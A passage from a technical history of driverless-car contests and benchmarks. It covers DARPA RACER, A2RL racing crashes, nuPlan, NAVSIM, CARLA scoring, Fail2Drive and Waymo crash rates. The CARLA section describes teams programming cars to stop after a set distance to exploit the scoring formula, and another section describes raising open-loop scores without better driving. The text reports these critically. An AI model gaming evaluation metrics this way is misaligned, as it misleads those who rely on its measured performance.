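Since then, mileage has become a more practical source of evidence than RAND's report suggested. Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025, according to Buntz. Even if nobody had died in them, by the rule of three the true death rate could still have been nearly three times RAND's benchmark. But a service of that size can reach 275 million miles in a few years. Kalra and Paddock were right that companies could not gather such evidence before letting the public ride. They recommended pilot studies and rules that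 regulators would revise as they learned more, and the evidence has largely accumulated that way. A company argues that its cars are safe before removing the driver, then checks that claim against crash rates on the road.

### The Army's deadline and the return to the desert

The military did not meet the goal behind the contests, which was to have a fleet of unmanned ground vehicles by 2015. Urmson notes that the National Research Council had already judged the goal unachievable in 2002, two years before the first race. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled the Future Combat System, the programme to which the goal was tied. Armed forces were much faster to adopt unmanned aircraft, which encounter far fewer obstacles than ground vehicles. Buntz reports that Russia and Ukraine were flying thousands of drones a day in 2024.

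DARPA later returned to off-road driving with a research programme called RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). It gave the teams identical vehicles and asked them to cross open country without relying on roads or detailed maps. In the first field experiment, at Fort Irwin in California in 2022, the vehicles made more than 40 runs of about two miles each and reached just under 20 miles per hour. Stanley had averaged 19 miles per hour in 2005, but on a route that DARPA had marked out.

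The main difficulty at Fort Irwin was identifying, classifying and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds. Stanley's software could not tell tall grass from rocks, but this mattered little on a desert road. Off the road, a vehicle needs to tell bushes from rocks, because it may find no way through if it avoids every bush, and it will hit any rock it mistakes for one. Later tests included steep hills and slippery ground, where the vehicle also had to predict whether it could keep its grip. By late 2023 the teams were driving three to ten miles at a time over unfamiliar ground in Texas, at up to 30 miles per hour.

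## 2017 to 2026: races between driverless cars on tracks

Driverless racing moved onto racing circuits, where organisers give every team the same car and teams supply the software. Roborace, one of the first series, planned one-hour races for ten teams with two cars each, as Korosec (2016) reported in Fortune. Its actual events were smaller. At Modena in May 2019, each car was to set a qualifying time alone before a ten-lap race between two cars.

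*er.autopilot 1.0* (Raji et al., 2023) reports that thirty university teams entered the Indy Autonomous Challenge and nine got past its simulation stage. At the first race, in Indianapolis in October 2021, each car drove the oval alone and steered around two fixed obstacles. In later events, two cars competed against each other.

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) put more cars on the track together. Eight teams competed for $2.25 million at the Yas Marina circuit in April 2024, with four cars in the final. Six cars raced in the 2025 final, and five raced at Imola, Italy, in September 2026.

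A2RL's rules settle much of what drivers on a road have to negotiate. In 2024, the leading car could keep its line until the car behind was far enough alongside. The leader then had to leave that car whatever room had been available when the overtaking attempt began. By 2025, a leader with a rival less than 15 metres behind had to leave at least 3.5 metres free on the overtaking side (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, *Mission Performance*, 2026). Officials could also limit every car to 80 km/h by sending a digital yellow flag.

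### Grip, reaction time and rivals

A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which it shares between turning and braking. Betz, Heilmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving—A Crash Explained in Detail*, describe how the Roborace team from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) represented this limit:

(|aₓ| / aₓ,max)ᵇ + (|a_y| / a_y,max)ᵇ ≤ 1

Here aₓ is acceleration or braking, a_y is sideways acceleration, and the two maxima are the most the tyres can produce in each direction alone. The exponent b, between 1 and 2, sets how steeply using grip in one direction reduces what is left for the other. With b = 2, a car using 80 percent of its grip to turn has 60 percent of its full braking left. Ordinary drivers rarely come near this limit, but TUM's car at the 2024 A2RL event reached about 20 metres per second squared, or 2 g, in both directions.

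High speed leaves little time to react. TUM's software could track other cars up to 200 metres away, a distance its car covered in less than three seconds at its top speed of 70 metres a second. Computers can react faster than people. Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026), in *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, measured a delay of 277 milliseconds between sensing and action in their own student car, compared with a typical 600 to 700 milliseconds for human drivers. At 250 km/h, a car travels 19 metres during the computer's delay and 42 to 49 metres during a person's. The comparison somewhat overstates the computer's advantage, because an experienced racing driver often anticipates what is about to happen.

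The software also has to predict the movements of rivals that are trying to stay ahead. TUM's software assumed that each rival would roughly follow the fastest line round the track. If a rival was 40 percent of the way from that line to the edge, the software predicted that it would stay at 40 percent for the next few seconds.

### The grip map that helped win in Abu Dhabi

TUM won the 2024 final, and Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, name a grip map as one of the main reasons. Grip on a racetrack commonly varies by 50 percent from place to place, because of rubber, debris and differences in the surface. The map divided the track into cells and gave each a multiplier, θ. The highest acceleration that the software allowed in a cell was

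a_max = θ × ã_max(v, a_z)

where ã_max is the car's general limit at speed v and vertical acceleration a_z, which changes over crests and dips. The highest speed in a bend of radius R is then √(θ × ã_max × R). If the general limit is 20 metres per second squared and the radius is 50 metres, a multiplier of 1 allows 114 km/h and a multiplier of 0.8 allows 102. The planner penalised or discarded any path that needed more than the map allowed. Cells away from the racing line could have lower values, which made the car more cautious when it pulled out to overtake.

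Engineers raised the limits step by step after test runs, starting with slow corners and those with wide run-off areas. In several corners TUM's steering software was the weak point, so the engineers kept the limit low there even if the tyres had more grip available. The map therefore recorded where the software drove badly as well as where the track was slippery.

After two months of preparation with a car new to the team, TUM's best lap took 118.985 seconds, less than 10 percent slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat. According to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026), A2RL puts the gap between its best cars and a professional at about 10 seconds in 2024 and 1.58 seconds in 2025. But the 2025 races used a shorter layout, with laps of about 59 seconds. If the 2025 comparison also used that layout, the gap fell from about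 9 percent to 3 percent, a smaller proportional drop than in seconds.

Hoffmann and colleagues found the map laborious to make and wanted the car to build it while driving. Unimore, the team from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, used a partly automatic method in the 2025 final. Its software raised the limits in each sector of the track after a stable lap and lowered them if the car had slid or strayed too far from its line.

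On lap ten, a motion sensor gave false readings for about half a second, and the software lowered the limits in that sector. Lambertini and colleagues present this as a fault that the car managed safely by itself, but the lower limits applied only from the next lap, after the false readings had stopped, so other parts of the software must have kept the car on the track. In a separate test on old tyres, the rear of the car began to slide, and the team concluded that the software's thresholds had not been set cautiously enough.

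### A gentler setting causes a crash

TUM's Roborace car had driven for about 20 test days before it crashed at Modena. The crash happened at the start of a cool-down lap, after the car had set its qualifying time:

1. The software lowered the grip limit from 92.5 to 80 percent of its full value. It made this change at the last point on its map, which the team had assumed was the finish line. At Modena that point was about 170 metres past the line, close to the first corner.
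2. With a lower limit, the software also allowed itself less braking, just as the car needed to slow down from nearly 200 km/h.
3. As the car turned in, the software assigned more of the reduced limit to turning. At about 100 km/h it calculated that there was no grip left for braking. On the previous lap it had slowed to 65 km/h.
4. Cornering force grows with the square of speed, so the same bend takes about 2.4 times as much grip at 100 km/h as at 65. The car slid wide into the gravel and hit a tyre barrier at about 60 km/h.

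An emergency plan should have stopped the car, but it used the same reduced limit and so did not increase the braking. The team had tied the plan to that limit as a quick fix at an earlier race in Spain, without tracing the underlying problem. The controller also switched to the emergency plan too late, only when the car was three metres off its line.

The team had changed the limit this way on other tracks and in simulation without trouble. A difference in the position of one map point was enough to cause the crash, so the earlier runs were poor evidence of robustness to a new track.

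Another Roborace car, run by the team SIT Acronis Autonomous, crashed within seconds of leaving the grid at Thruxton, England, in October 2020. In a Reddit comment quoted by The Drive, an engineer from the team said the fault began on an earlier lap, while a person was driving the car to the start. The steering signal became "not a number", a value software produces when a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero. The steering then locked fully to the right. When officials released the car, it accelerated normally and drove into the pit wall.

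Comparisons with "not a number" are false, so a simple check for too large a steering angle will miss that value. A check that the wheels were pointing along the planned path would probably have kept the car on the starting grid. Autoblog (2020) reported that a car from Graz lost track of its position in the same event and ended its run early.

### Cars that slowed unexpectedly

Some faults in the Indy and A2RL races were ordinary. Unimore missed a million-dollar prize at Indianapolis because its programmers had entered the wrong number of laps. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) reports that TUM once lost control of its Indy car while trying to raise its top speed, and that the team found several root causes. In the first A2RL time trials, cars swerved, spun and stopped with no other car nearby. When cars shared the track in 2024, some stopped and others queued behind them, unable to overtake.

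The collisions in A2RL's three seasons have more in common. In 2024, TUM's software planned to follow a rival through two corners, but the rival braked earlier than predicted and TUM's car hit it. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the software's reliance on a single predicted path for each rival. Their simulations were unlikely to expose this weakness because every simulated rival ran a version of TUM's own software.

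In the 2025 final, Unimore was leading when it hit a slower car from the Constructor team in mid-corner, according to Particle.news' *TUM Retains A2RL Crown After Backmarker Collision Reshapes Yas Marina Final*. *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros* (Martins, 2026) reports that at Imola in 2026, Unimore's car lost its lidar and radar data while leading and began a safety stop, braking at about 1 g. A car from PoliMOVE, the Milan Polytechnic team, was 1.5 seconds behind. Its software detected Unimore's car and started to steer away, but the two cars still collided.

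Martins writes that PoliMOVE had too little time and space, but in principle the gap was long enough for an ordinary emergency stop. If two identical cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the one behind can avoid a collision by starting to brake within 1.5 seconds after the one in front, minus the fraction of a second it takes to travel one car length. A processing delay of a few tenths of a second would use up only part of that time. The software may have taken too long to determine that the race leader was stopping, or the car may have been unable to brake fully while swerving in a bend.

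TUM, champion in the previous two seasons, had already retired with a rear-brake fault, so only two of the five cars finished. The winner, Kinetiz, had qualified almost three seconds a lap slower than Unimore. In testing, the fastest driverless lap had come within 0.85 seconds of a professional driver's benchmark. The cars could lap fast, but as in the desert in 2005, the result depended mostly on which of them kept running.

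### How Unimore breaks its own software

Unimore tests for such faults before it takes a car to the track. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that intercepts and alters messages between parts of the driving software. It can delay a sensor reading, add noise to it, repeat an old value or cut it off. Engineers can also shut down a whole component, such as the main controller, to check whether a backup stops the car. Whenever a programmer proposes a code change, the system automatically runs a standard simulated drive, with extra tests for the affected functions.

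In one simulated overtake at Las Vegas, Unimore's car approaches a rival at 270 km/h while the rival is travelling at 220 km/h. The simulation then cuts off satellite positioning and the optical speed sensor, and delays both the motion sensors and the lidar-based position estimate by 100 milliseconds, in which a car at 270 km/h travels 7.5 metres. The car wobbles slightly, completes the pass and stops safely. When the lidar-based estimate is 500 milliseconds late, equivalent to 37.5 metres of travel, the car hits the rival and leaves the track. By increasing the delay between runs, engineers can find roughly how much delay the software can tolerate, which they cannot learn from a single race.

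Unimore also recreated a failure from the 2024 A2RL final, which it had led until the last lap. As the car entered turn 5, its motion sensors dropped out for 400 milliseconds and the lidar-based position estimate drifted off the track. The software rejected that estimate and stopped the car. TUM made its winning pass at the same corner, so the fault probably helped decide the race. In simulation, the car could have continued for a while without the estimate, and might have kept racing if the estimate had recovered in time. Unimore uses such results to choose how much uncertainty to tolerate before stopping the car. This is a sensible use of simulation, but racing teams have a reason to tolerate more uncertainty because a needless stop loses them a prize.

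The simulator could not reproduce raw lidar or camera data, and the simulated rival cars were "ghosts" that the car could pass through. For severe sensor faults, Lambertini and colleagues found it convenient to switch off every check except whether the car stayed within the track. Unimore's stop at Imola would have passed that check, even though it left a stationary car in front of PoliMOVE.

### Does racing make road cars safer?

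Teams argue that racing gives engineers practice with emergencies that are rare on the road. TUM's paper *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022) gives evasive manoeuvres as an example, and Hoffmann and colleagues hope to demonstrate "increased safety through agility". The head of the research council that runs A2RL made a similar case after Imola, saying the race's wider value lay in what it revealed about reliability, resilience and real-time decisions, according to EVs and Beyond's *Five cars, no drivers*.

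Physics supports part of this. Suppose a car at 50 km/h has to move two metres sideways to miss an obstacle. If it accelerates sideways at a rate a for half the manoeuvre and slows its sideways movement at the same rate for the other half, it needs a time of

2 × √(2 / a)

At a moderate 4 metres per second squared, this takes 1.4 seconds, or about 20 metres of road. At 8, near the limit on dry asphalt, it takes one second, or 14 metres. The six metres saved could easily prevent a collision. But the car would save the same distance by recognising the obstacle 0.4 seconds sooner, and racing gives engineers little practice at building cars that recognise the things found on a street.

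The only other road users on these tracks are nearly identical race cars. Before searching for them, TUM's software discarded lidar points from dust, reflections and anything outside the track, which helped cut about 200,000 points to 4,000. On a street, a filter like that would discard a child waiting at the kerb. Predicting that everyone will follow the fastest line would also be of little use there. According to Amaritei and colleagues, the speed caps, staggered starts and wide safety margins in contests against human drivers are unrepresentative even of real head-to-head racing.

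Methods for handling faults should transfer better, because sensors and software fail on ordinary roads too. Unimore reported that its car lost satellite positioning as it entered a bend in an Indy final, switched to lidar and made a controlled stop from 145 miles per hour. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a system for another Indy car that watches for errors in perception, planning, control and communication, and argues that other autonomous vehicles could use the same methods. That is plausible for detecting faults, but the right response depends on the surroundings, and a road car that loses its sensors must account for the traffic behind it.

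Racing teams and robotaxi companies both map their routes in advance, but racing teams also adjust speeds, braking and grip limits for individual corners, and this tuning is harder to transfer to city streets. Before Imola, the teams had nine days of testing, some of it in rain and hail, on a closed circuit about five kilometres long. A taxi company could not spend nine days on every five kilometres of a city, and its streets would keep changing afterwards. The teams' case that their work transfers to road cars is based on arguments and demonstrations, not on the crash rates of road cars that use their software.

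## 2017 to 2026: driving contests in simulators and on recorded data

Neither the driverless racing at Imola nor DARPA's 2007 final included pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. In a simulator, organisers can add them without endangering anyone. CARLA, a simulator released in 2017 that became the standard for this research, can also produce fog, darkness or an ambulance approaching from behind. Teams in CARLA's contest may submit software 20 times a month, whereas a DARPA finalist had one attempt.

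Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*, list cost, safety and repeatability among the reasons for testing in simulation. They also warn that simulated sensor noise, weather and traffic differ subtly from real conditions, so software can do worse on real streets. Other contests avoid artificial scenery by using recordings of real drives, but a recording cannot react to the software under test, which proved to be a major limitation.

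### A drift of one degree a second

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second, and a fault in its software turns it one degree further to the left every second. After t seconds the car is off course by about

½ × 10 × 0.0175 × t² ≈ 0.087t² metres

In an open-loop test, the software might plan a three-second path that ends about 80 centimetres from where the human driver went. Each new plan starts from the human driver's recorded position, so the error never grows beyond 80 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the car continues from wherever the software has steered it. In this example, it would be 1.4 metres off course after four seconds and 5.6 metres after eight, well outside its lane. Good software would correct the drift, but an open-loop test cannot show whether it does.

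In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues report that their learned planner (trained on examples of human driving) predicted the human driver's path well enough for a high open-loop score. When it controlled a simulated car, its small errors began to compound after half a second, and the car eventually left the road.

### High scores with no cameras

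For several years, researchers compared driving models on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, mainly by measuring how far each planned path lay from the human driver's. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) presented a small neural network that received only data on the car's own motion, such as its speed and past path. Its average error was about 20 percent lower than that of models that used camera or lidar data.

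Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, suspected that the past path gave away part of the answer, because a human had driven it. They removed it and kept the car's speed, acceleration, rate of turn and a simple driving command. The model still matched the leading systems:

| Model | What it used | Average distance from the human path | Plans with a collision | Plans that hit a kerb |
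|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | Own motion | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | Own motion and command | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

The main reason was that 73.9 percent of the data showed cars driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Li and colleagues also fed blank images to VAD. Its perception failed completely, but its plans hardly got worse. When they instead set the car's speed input to 100 metres a second, the plans became absurd.

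The last column of the table shows a measure that Li and colleagues added because the usual ones barely penalised driving off the road. On this measure, UniAD can be distinguished from the blind model, but VAD differs from it only slightly. The drifting car in the earlier example would also have scored fairly well on nuScenes, since UniAD's plans were off by an average of 75 centimetres after three seconds. These scores were therefore poor evidence that a model could drive, or even that it used its cameras to plan.

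### How an old rule won the 2023 nuPlan challenge

nuPlan added closed-loop tests. Its simulator took road maps and traffic from 1,300 hours of recorded driving and let the software control a car for 15 seconds at a time. The software did not have to perceive anything, because the simulator supplied the exact position of every road user.

Dauner and colleagues found that a car-following rule more than twenty years old, the Intelligent Driver Model, drove better in these tests than any learned planner they tried. It sets the car's acceleration to

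a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the gap to be kept. The constant a limits the acceleration, and δ sets how sharply it falls as the car nears its target speed. On an empty road, a slow car accelerates at nearly a. As the gap shrinks towards s*, the last term approaches 1 and the car starts to brake.

They then built a planner around the rule. It generated 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulated each for four seconds, and chose the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If the best path still led to a collision within two seconds, the car made an emergency stop.

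| Planner | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, traffic replayed | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned planner in closed loop (PlanCNN) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| Rule with 15 candidates | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Network that ignored all other traffic | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Rule with learned correction | 92 | 93 | 84 |

The challenge ranked teams by the average of the three scores, so a planner that drove well but predicted human driving poorly was at a disadvantage. Dauner and colleagues noticed that the simulated car used only the first two seconds of each eight-second plan. They let a learned model adjust the last six seconds, which doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

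An early version of this hybrid placed first in a field of 25 teams with an average score of 90, ahead of the runner-up's 87. Without the learned correction, the average in the table would be about 76, so a planner that drove identically but lacked the correction would have lost. The team said that the correction did not improve the driving and recommended against using open-loop scores as the main measure of a planner.

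The result is good evidence that researchers had dismissed simple rules too early, but weaker evidence that rules are enough for city driving. The planner scored paths in much the same way as the official measure, and it could not change lanes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes it as tending to be overly conservative for that reason. Dauner and colleagues also pointed out that the simulated traffic was either too aggressive, because it followed the recording regardless of the test car, or unrealistically passive. A replay of the human driver's path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, 12 points below the winning method, which is more reason to doubt the measure than the driver.

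The organisers concluded more modestly in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that the best closed-loop planner was mostly rule-based and that learned planners needed further processing before they could drive in a closed loop.

### NAVSIM and the views from beside the path

A newer series of tests called NAVSIM has taken over much of the role of nuScenes and nuPlan in these contests. As *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains, its first version replaced similarity to the human driver with measures borrowed from closed-loop simulation, such as progress. The second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe, also tests whether software can recover from its own errors:

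1. The software receives real camera images and plans four seconds of driving. A simple simulator carries out the plan and scores it.
2. The software then receives artificial images of the same street from several places that the car might have reached. These start points lie up to two metres to either side of the human driver's position, at intervals of half a metre, and every five metres along the road.
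3. It makes a new plan from each place, and the simulator scores those plans too.
4. The final score is the first score multiplied by a weighted average of the others. Places close to where the first plan ended count most.

A view's weight is proportional to e^(−d²/0.2), where d is its distance in metres from the end of the plan, so a view half a metre away counts about 40 times as much as one a metre away. The organisers render all the images beforehand, which takes one to two hours per scene, but each scenario then needs only about 13 plans, compared with 80 in nuPlan.

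The second step revealed a weakness that tests on real images had not. One camera-based model scored 61.0 on artificial images from the human driver's position and 44.2 on images from the displaced positions. It identified roads and vehicles about equally well in both cases, so it evidently had more trouble planning from unfamiliar positions than recognising what was there.

In the 2025 contest, teams could use only publicly available data and pretrained models, and could not use future images. To win a prize, they had to keep their results public, submit a technical report, and hand over code if asked. According to OpenDriveLab, which hosted the contest, NVIDIA won the first round, and a team called Simple won the second with 53.06 points out of 100. *DiffVLA++* (2025), another entry in the second round, reached 49.12 with a component that used the contest's own measures to guide its choice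 of paths. This was legitimate, but software built around those measures also has their gaps.

Other vehicles in the simulator respond to the test car, but pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever it does, so NVIDIA's (2025) description of the simulator as "nonreactive" is only partly right. The scoring ignores any violation that the human driver committed in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car for crossing a line to get round an obstacle, but bad driving can also go unpenalised if the human driver did the same thing.

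By March 2026, the best camera-based model on the public ranking had 54.5 points. The rule-based planner from 2023 still led with 56.6, though it received exact positions instead of images. Researchers were still using the two-stage test in November, when *CodeWAM* (2026) described its scoring formula.

Cao and colleagues checked their method by comparing its scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, an improvement on the 0.83 for a test with only the first stage. But this compares one simulator with another, and nuPlan's traffic has the faults already described. The team did not claim any correlation with driving on real roads.

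### When stopping early beats driving on

CARLA's contest runs in a closed loop throughout, and its software has to perceive the road through simulated sensors. Each entrant drives a set of routes, described by points that can be hundreds of metres apart. The driving score for a route is

R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied P by 0.50, each collision with another vehicle by 0.60, and each collision with a fixed object by 0.65. Running a red light cost a factor of 0.70 and running a stop sign 0.80. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* had used the same five factors.

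A car that stopped halfway without incident scored 50, while one that finished with two vehicle collisions scored 100 × 0.6², or 36. That order is reasonable on a short drive, since two collisions are serious. But in 2023 the contest moved to new regions, routes and traffic scenarios (CARLA, 2023). The official validation routes averaged more than 12 kilometres, with around 100 scenarios on each, so even a fairly good car would collect many penalties.

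Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this meant for entrants. Suppose a car's infractions reduce P by a factor I for every kilometre it drives. After d kilometres of a route of length L, its expected score is roughly

100 × (d/L) × I^d

The first part grows steadily with distance, while the second shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks at d = −1/ln(I) and then falls. For the team's own model, I was about 0.43, so the best place to stop was after 1.18 kilometres. This distance does not depend on the length of the route, and the software could decide when to stop by tracking how far it had driven, without judging the road ahead.

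Zimmerlin and colleagues programmed their car to stop after 1.5 kilometres. On the validation routes, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while the share of the route it completed fell from 68.5 to 11.5 percent. In the 2024 challenge, the team came second in the track that allowed only sensors and first in the one that also supplied a map. Even the top entry in the sensor track completed only 18.1 percent of the test routes. The team inferred that all the good entries were stopping early, either deliberately or in effect. A car that gets stuck also completes little of its route, so the low figure doesn't show whether the stopping was deliberate.

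They wrote that the gain "does not reflect any actual improvement in driving behavior", and proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre. The organisers had noticed the same tactic. In March 2025 they changed the penalty, explaining that participants were no longer trying to complete the route but to find the best moment to stop. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new formula:

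P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of each type and cⱼ is its coefficient, which is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for hitting a vehicle. The table applies both formulas to the two earlier examples and to an imaginary car that hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route.

| Run | Score before March 2025 | Score since |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after a fifth of the route, two collisions | 7.2 | 8.3 |
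| Stops halfway, five collisions | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| Finishes, ten collisions | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| Stops halfway, no collisions | 50 | 50 |
| Finishes, two collisions | 36 | 41.7 |

Under the new formula, a car with a steady rate of infractions always scores higher by driving on, so the trick of counting kilometres no longer works. Stopping halfway without a collision still scores higher than finishing with two collisions. Software could exploit this only if it could determine that the rest of the route was much more dangerous than the part already driven, which is much harder than counting kilometres.

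However, the change weakens the incentive to fix a car that already crashes often. A first infraction lowers the score about as much as before, but each later one lowers it by a smaller percentage. A car's tenth collision with a pedestrian halved its score under the old rules and now lowers it by only about 9 percent.

Small score differences in these rankings also deserve little weight. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the same software's score could vary by more than one point between submissions, and only 1.3 points separated first and second place in the sensor track.

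### Fewer infractions after a wrong turn

A related problem arises when researchers look at the infraction score, P, by itself. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested two driving models that follow written directions. Each model drove the same CARLA routes, with the same weather and traffic, and only the wording of the directions changed. Some versions were paraphrases, some left out details such as which way to turn, some had typing errors, and some told the car to ignore its navigation and go the other way.

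On the full set of routes, paraphrasing the directions improved the infraction score of one model, BEVDriver, from 0.82 to 0.96. But the share of the route it completed fell from 60 to 45 percent, and its driving score fell from 48.9 to 43.3. In a second experiment, in which a language model rewrote the directions, vague wording improved BEVDriver's infraction score by 0.165 and cut route completion by almost 25 percentage points. Hamid and colleagues explained that the infraction score improved because the car left its route early and had less opportunity to commit infractions, not because it drove more safely.

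The shorter distance probably explains only part of the rise in the infraction score. If infractions had occurred at a steady rate, driving 45 percent of the route instead of 60 would have raised the score only to about 0.86. Cars that take a wrong turn early may also miss the most difficult junctions, although averages over many routes cannot show whether this happened. Either way, an infraction score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the intended route the car drove.

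In the other model, LMDrive, typing errors from fixed templates raised the average driving score on the full routes by 9.4 points, while those written by the language model lowered it by 5.0. LMDrive was probably so sensitive to wording that harmless changes could raise or lower its score. Misleading directions were more consistently harmful. On a set of shorter routes, misleading directions from templates roughly halved both models' driving scores.

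### Fail2Drive: the same street with one thing changed

A high score in CARLA's contests can also reflect familiarity with the test scenarios rather than driving skill. Researchers often train models on the same kinds of scenario they later use for testing, and models can learn habits that work only in those scenarios. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found that nearly all the leading models recovered from steering errors by heading for the next route point the organisers had supplied. CARLA now warns entrants not to rely on these points as their main way of navigating.

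*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures this kind of dependence with 200 short routes in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair use the same place and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes one thing about it. For example, a pedestrian crossing the road might become an animal, or a construction site might lose its warning sign. Since everything else stays fixed, any difference in the results is probably due to the change. The altered routes cover 17 new types of scenario, and the rules forbid training on them.

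The team ran seven learned models three times each. All seven did worse on the altered routes, where their success rates were on average 22.8 percent lower than on the familiar ones.

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
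| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

PlanT 2.0 had an unfair advantage because the simulator gave it the true positions of all objects. It was the best model on the familiar routes, but on the altered routes it fell behind TransFuser++, which used a camera and lidar. Orion's performance dropped the least, but it failed about half the time even on familiar routes. A rule-based planner that the team had extended to handle the new scenarios succeeded on 95.3 percent of the altered routes. It also knew the true positions, so it is not a fair competitor, but its result shows that nearly all the routes could be driven.

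For the four strongest models, the size of the drop depended heavily on what the change required of the car. The team combined the driving score and success rate into one figure, their harmonic mean:

- Where the car needed an unfamiliar kind of behaviour, such as waiting behind people walking in the road, the figure fell by 53.6 percent.
- Where it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, the figure fell by 33.6 percent.
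- Where it only had to slow down or stop for something that looked different, the figure fell by 7.2 percent.
- Where the right response was to ignore the change, most models lost little.

The individual failures suggest that the models had learned to respond to particular objects rather than to obstacles in general. TransFuser++ handled some construction sites with the large warning sign in place, but failed every time without it. PlanT 2.0 relied on the traffic cones, and its score fell from 100 to 0 when the team removed them and left the sign. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox was placed much like a cone. In 2024, Zimmerlin and colleagues had similarly noticed that their version of TransFuser++ changed lanes to pass a construction site, then stayed in the oncoming lane once the cones had left the camera's view.

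When a wall blocked the whole road, the scores of all four models fell from nearly perfect to zero. Most of these walls carried a large photograph of a road, which several models mistook for the real one. The photograph could explain the failure of a model that relied only on cameras, but TransFuser++ also had lidar, which can detect a wall regardless of what is printed on it. In another test, trucks or hay bales blocked the road completely. TransFuser++ sometimes detected the vehicle in front of it and still planned to continue at full speed.

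SimLingo, which can describe its decisions in words, collided with people walking along the road in 87 percent of runs. Its descriptions often mentioned following a car or cyclist that was not there. The two models that displayed the objects they had detected, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles.

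Some results were better. Three of the four models stopped as well as before at signs partly covered by stickers, snow or other textures. SimLingo's failure rate at stop signs rose from 6 to 33 percent, but it had recognised the signs and stopped too far from the line. CARLA recorded this as an infraction, though it is a much less serious fault than not stopping.

The models had trouble with situations that are rare in any city, such as a crocodile on the road or a wall with a photograph on it, but also with blocked roads, missing warning signs and people walking in a lane, which are not rare. Most had no working fallback for such cases and kept following the lane. A race with a fixed course might never have exposed this weakness.

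Gerstenecker and colleagues wrote that robustness in CARLA "is not sufficient for real-world robustness", because the simulator is only partly realistic and no list of rare events can be complete. But they argued that it is a necessary first step. This is convincing for models trained in CARLA, since software that cannot handle a missing cone in the simulator it was trained in is unlikely to handle a real street. It is less clear for software trained on real roads, which might do badly in CARLA only because the simulated images differ from its training data.

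## 2018 to 2026: failures of driverless cars in public service

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, compared with a combined total of about 360 miles for the six finishers of the 2007 Urban Challenge. Driverless taxis routinely encounter pedestrians, traffic lights and darkness, so their record is a good check on what the contests missed.

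### 271 million miles against human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo calculated all of these figures itself. Its crash counts come from reports that operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human rates come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. NHTSA publishes the crash reports but no comparison with human drivers.

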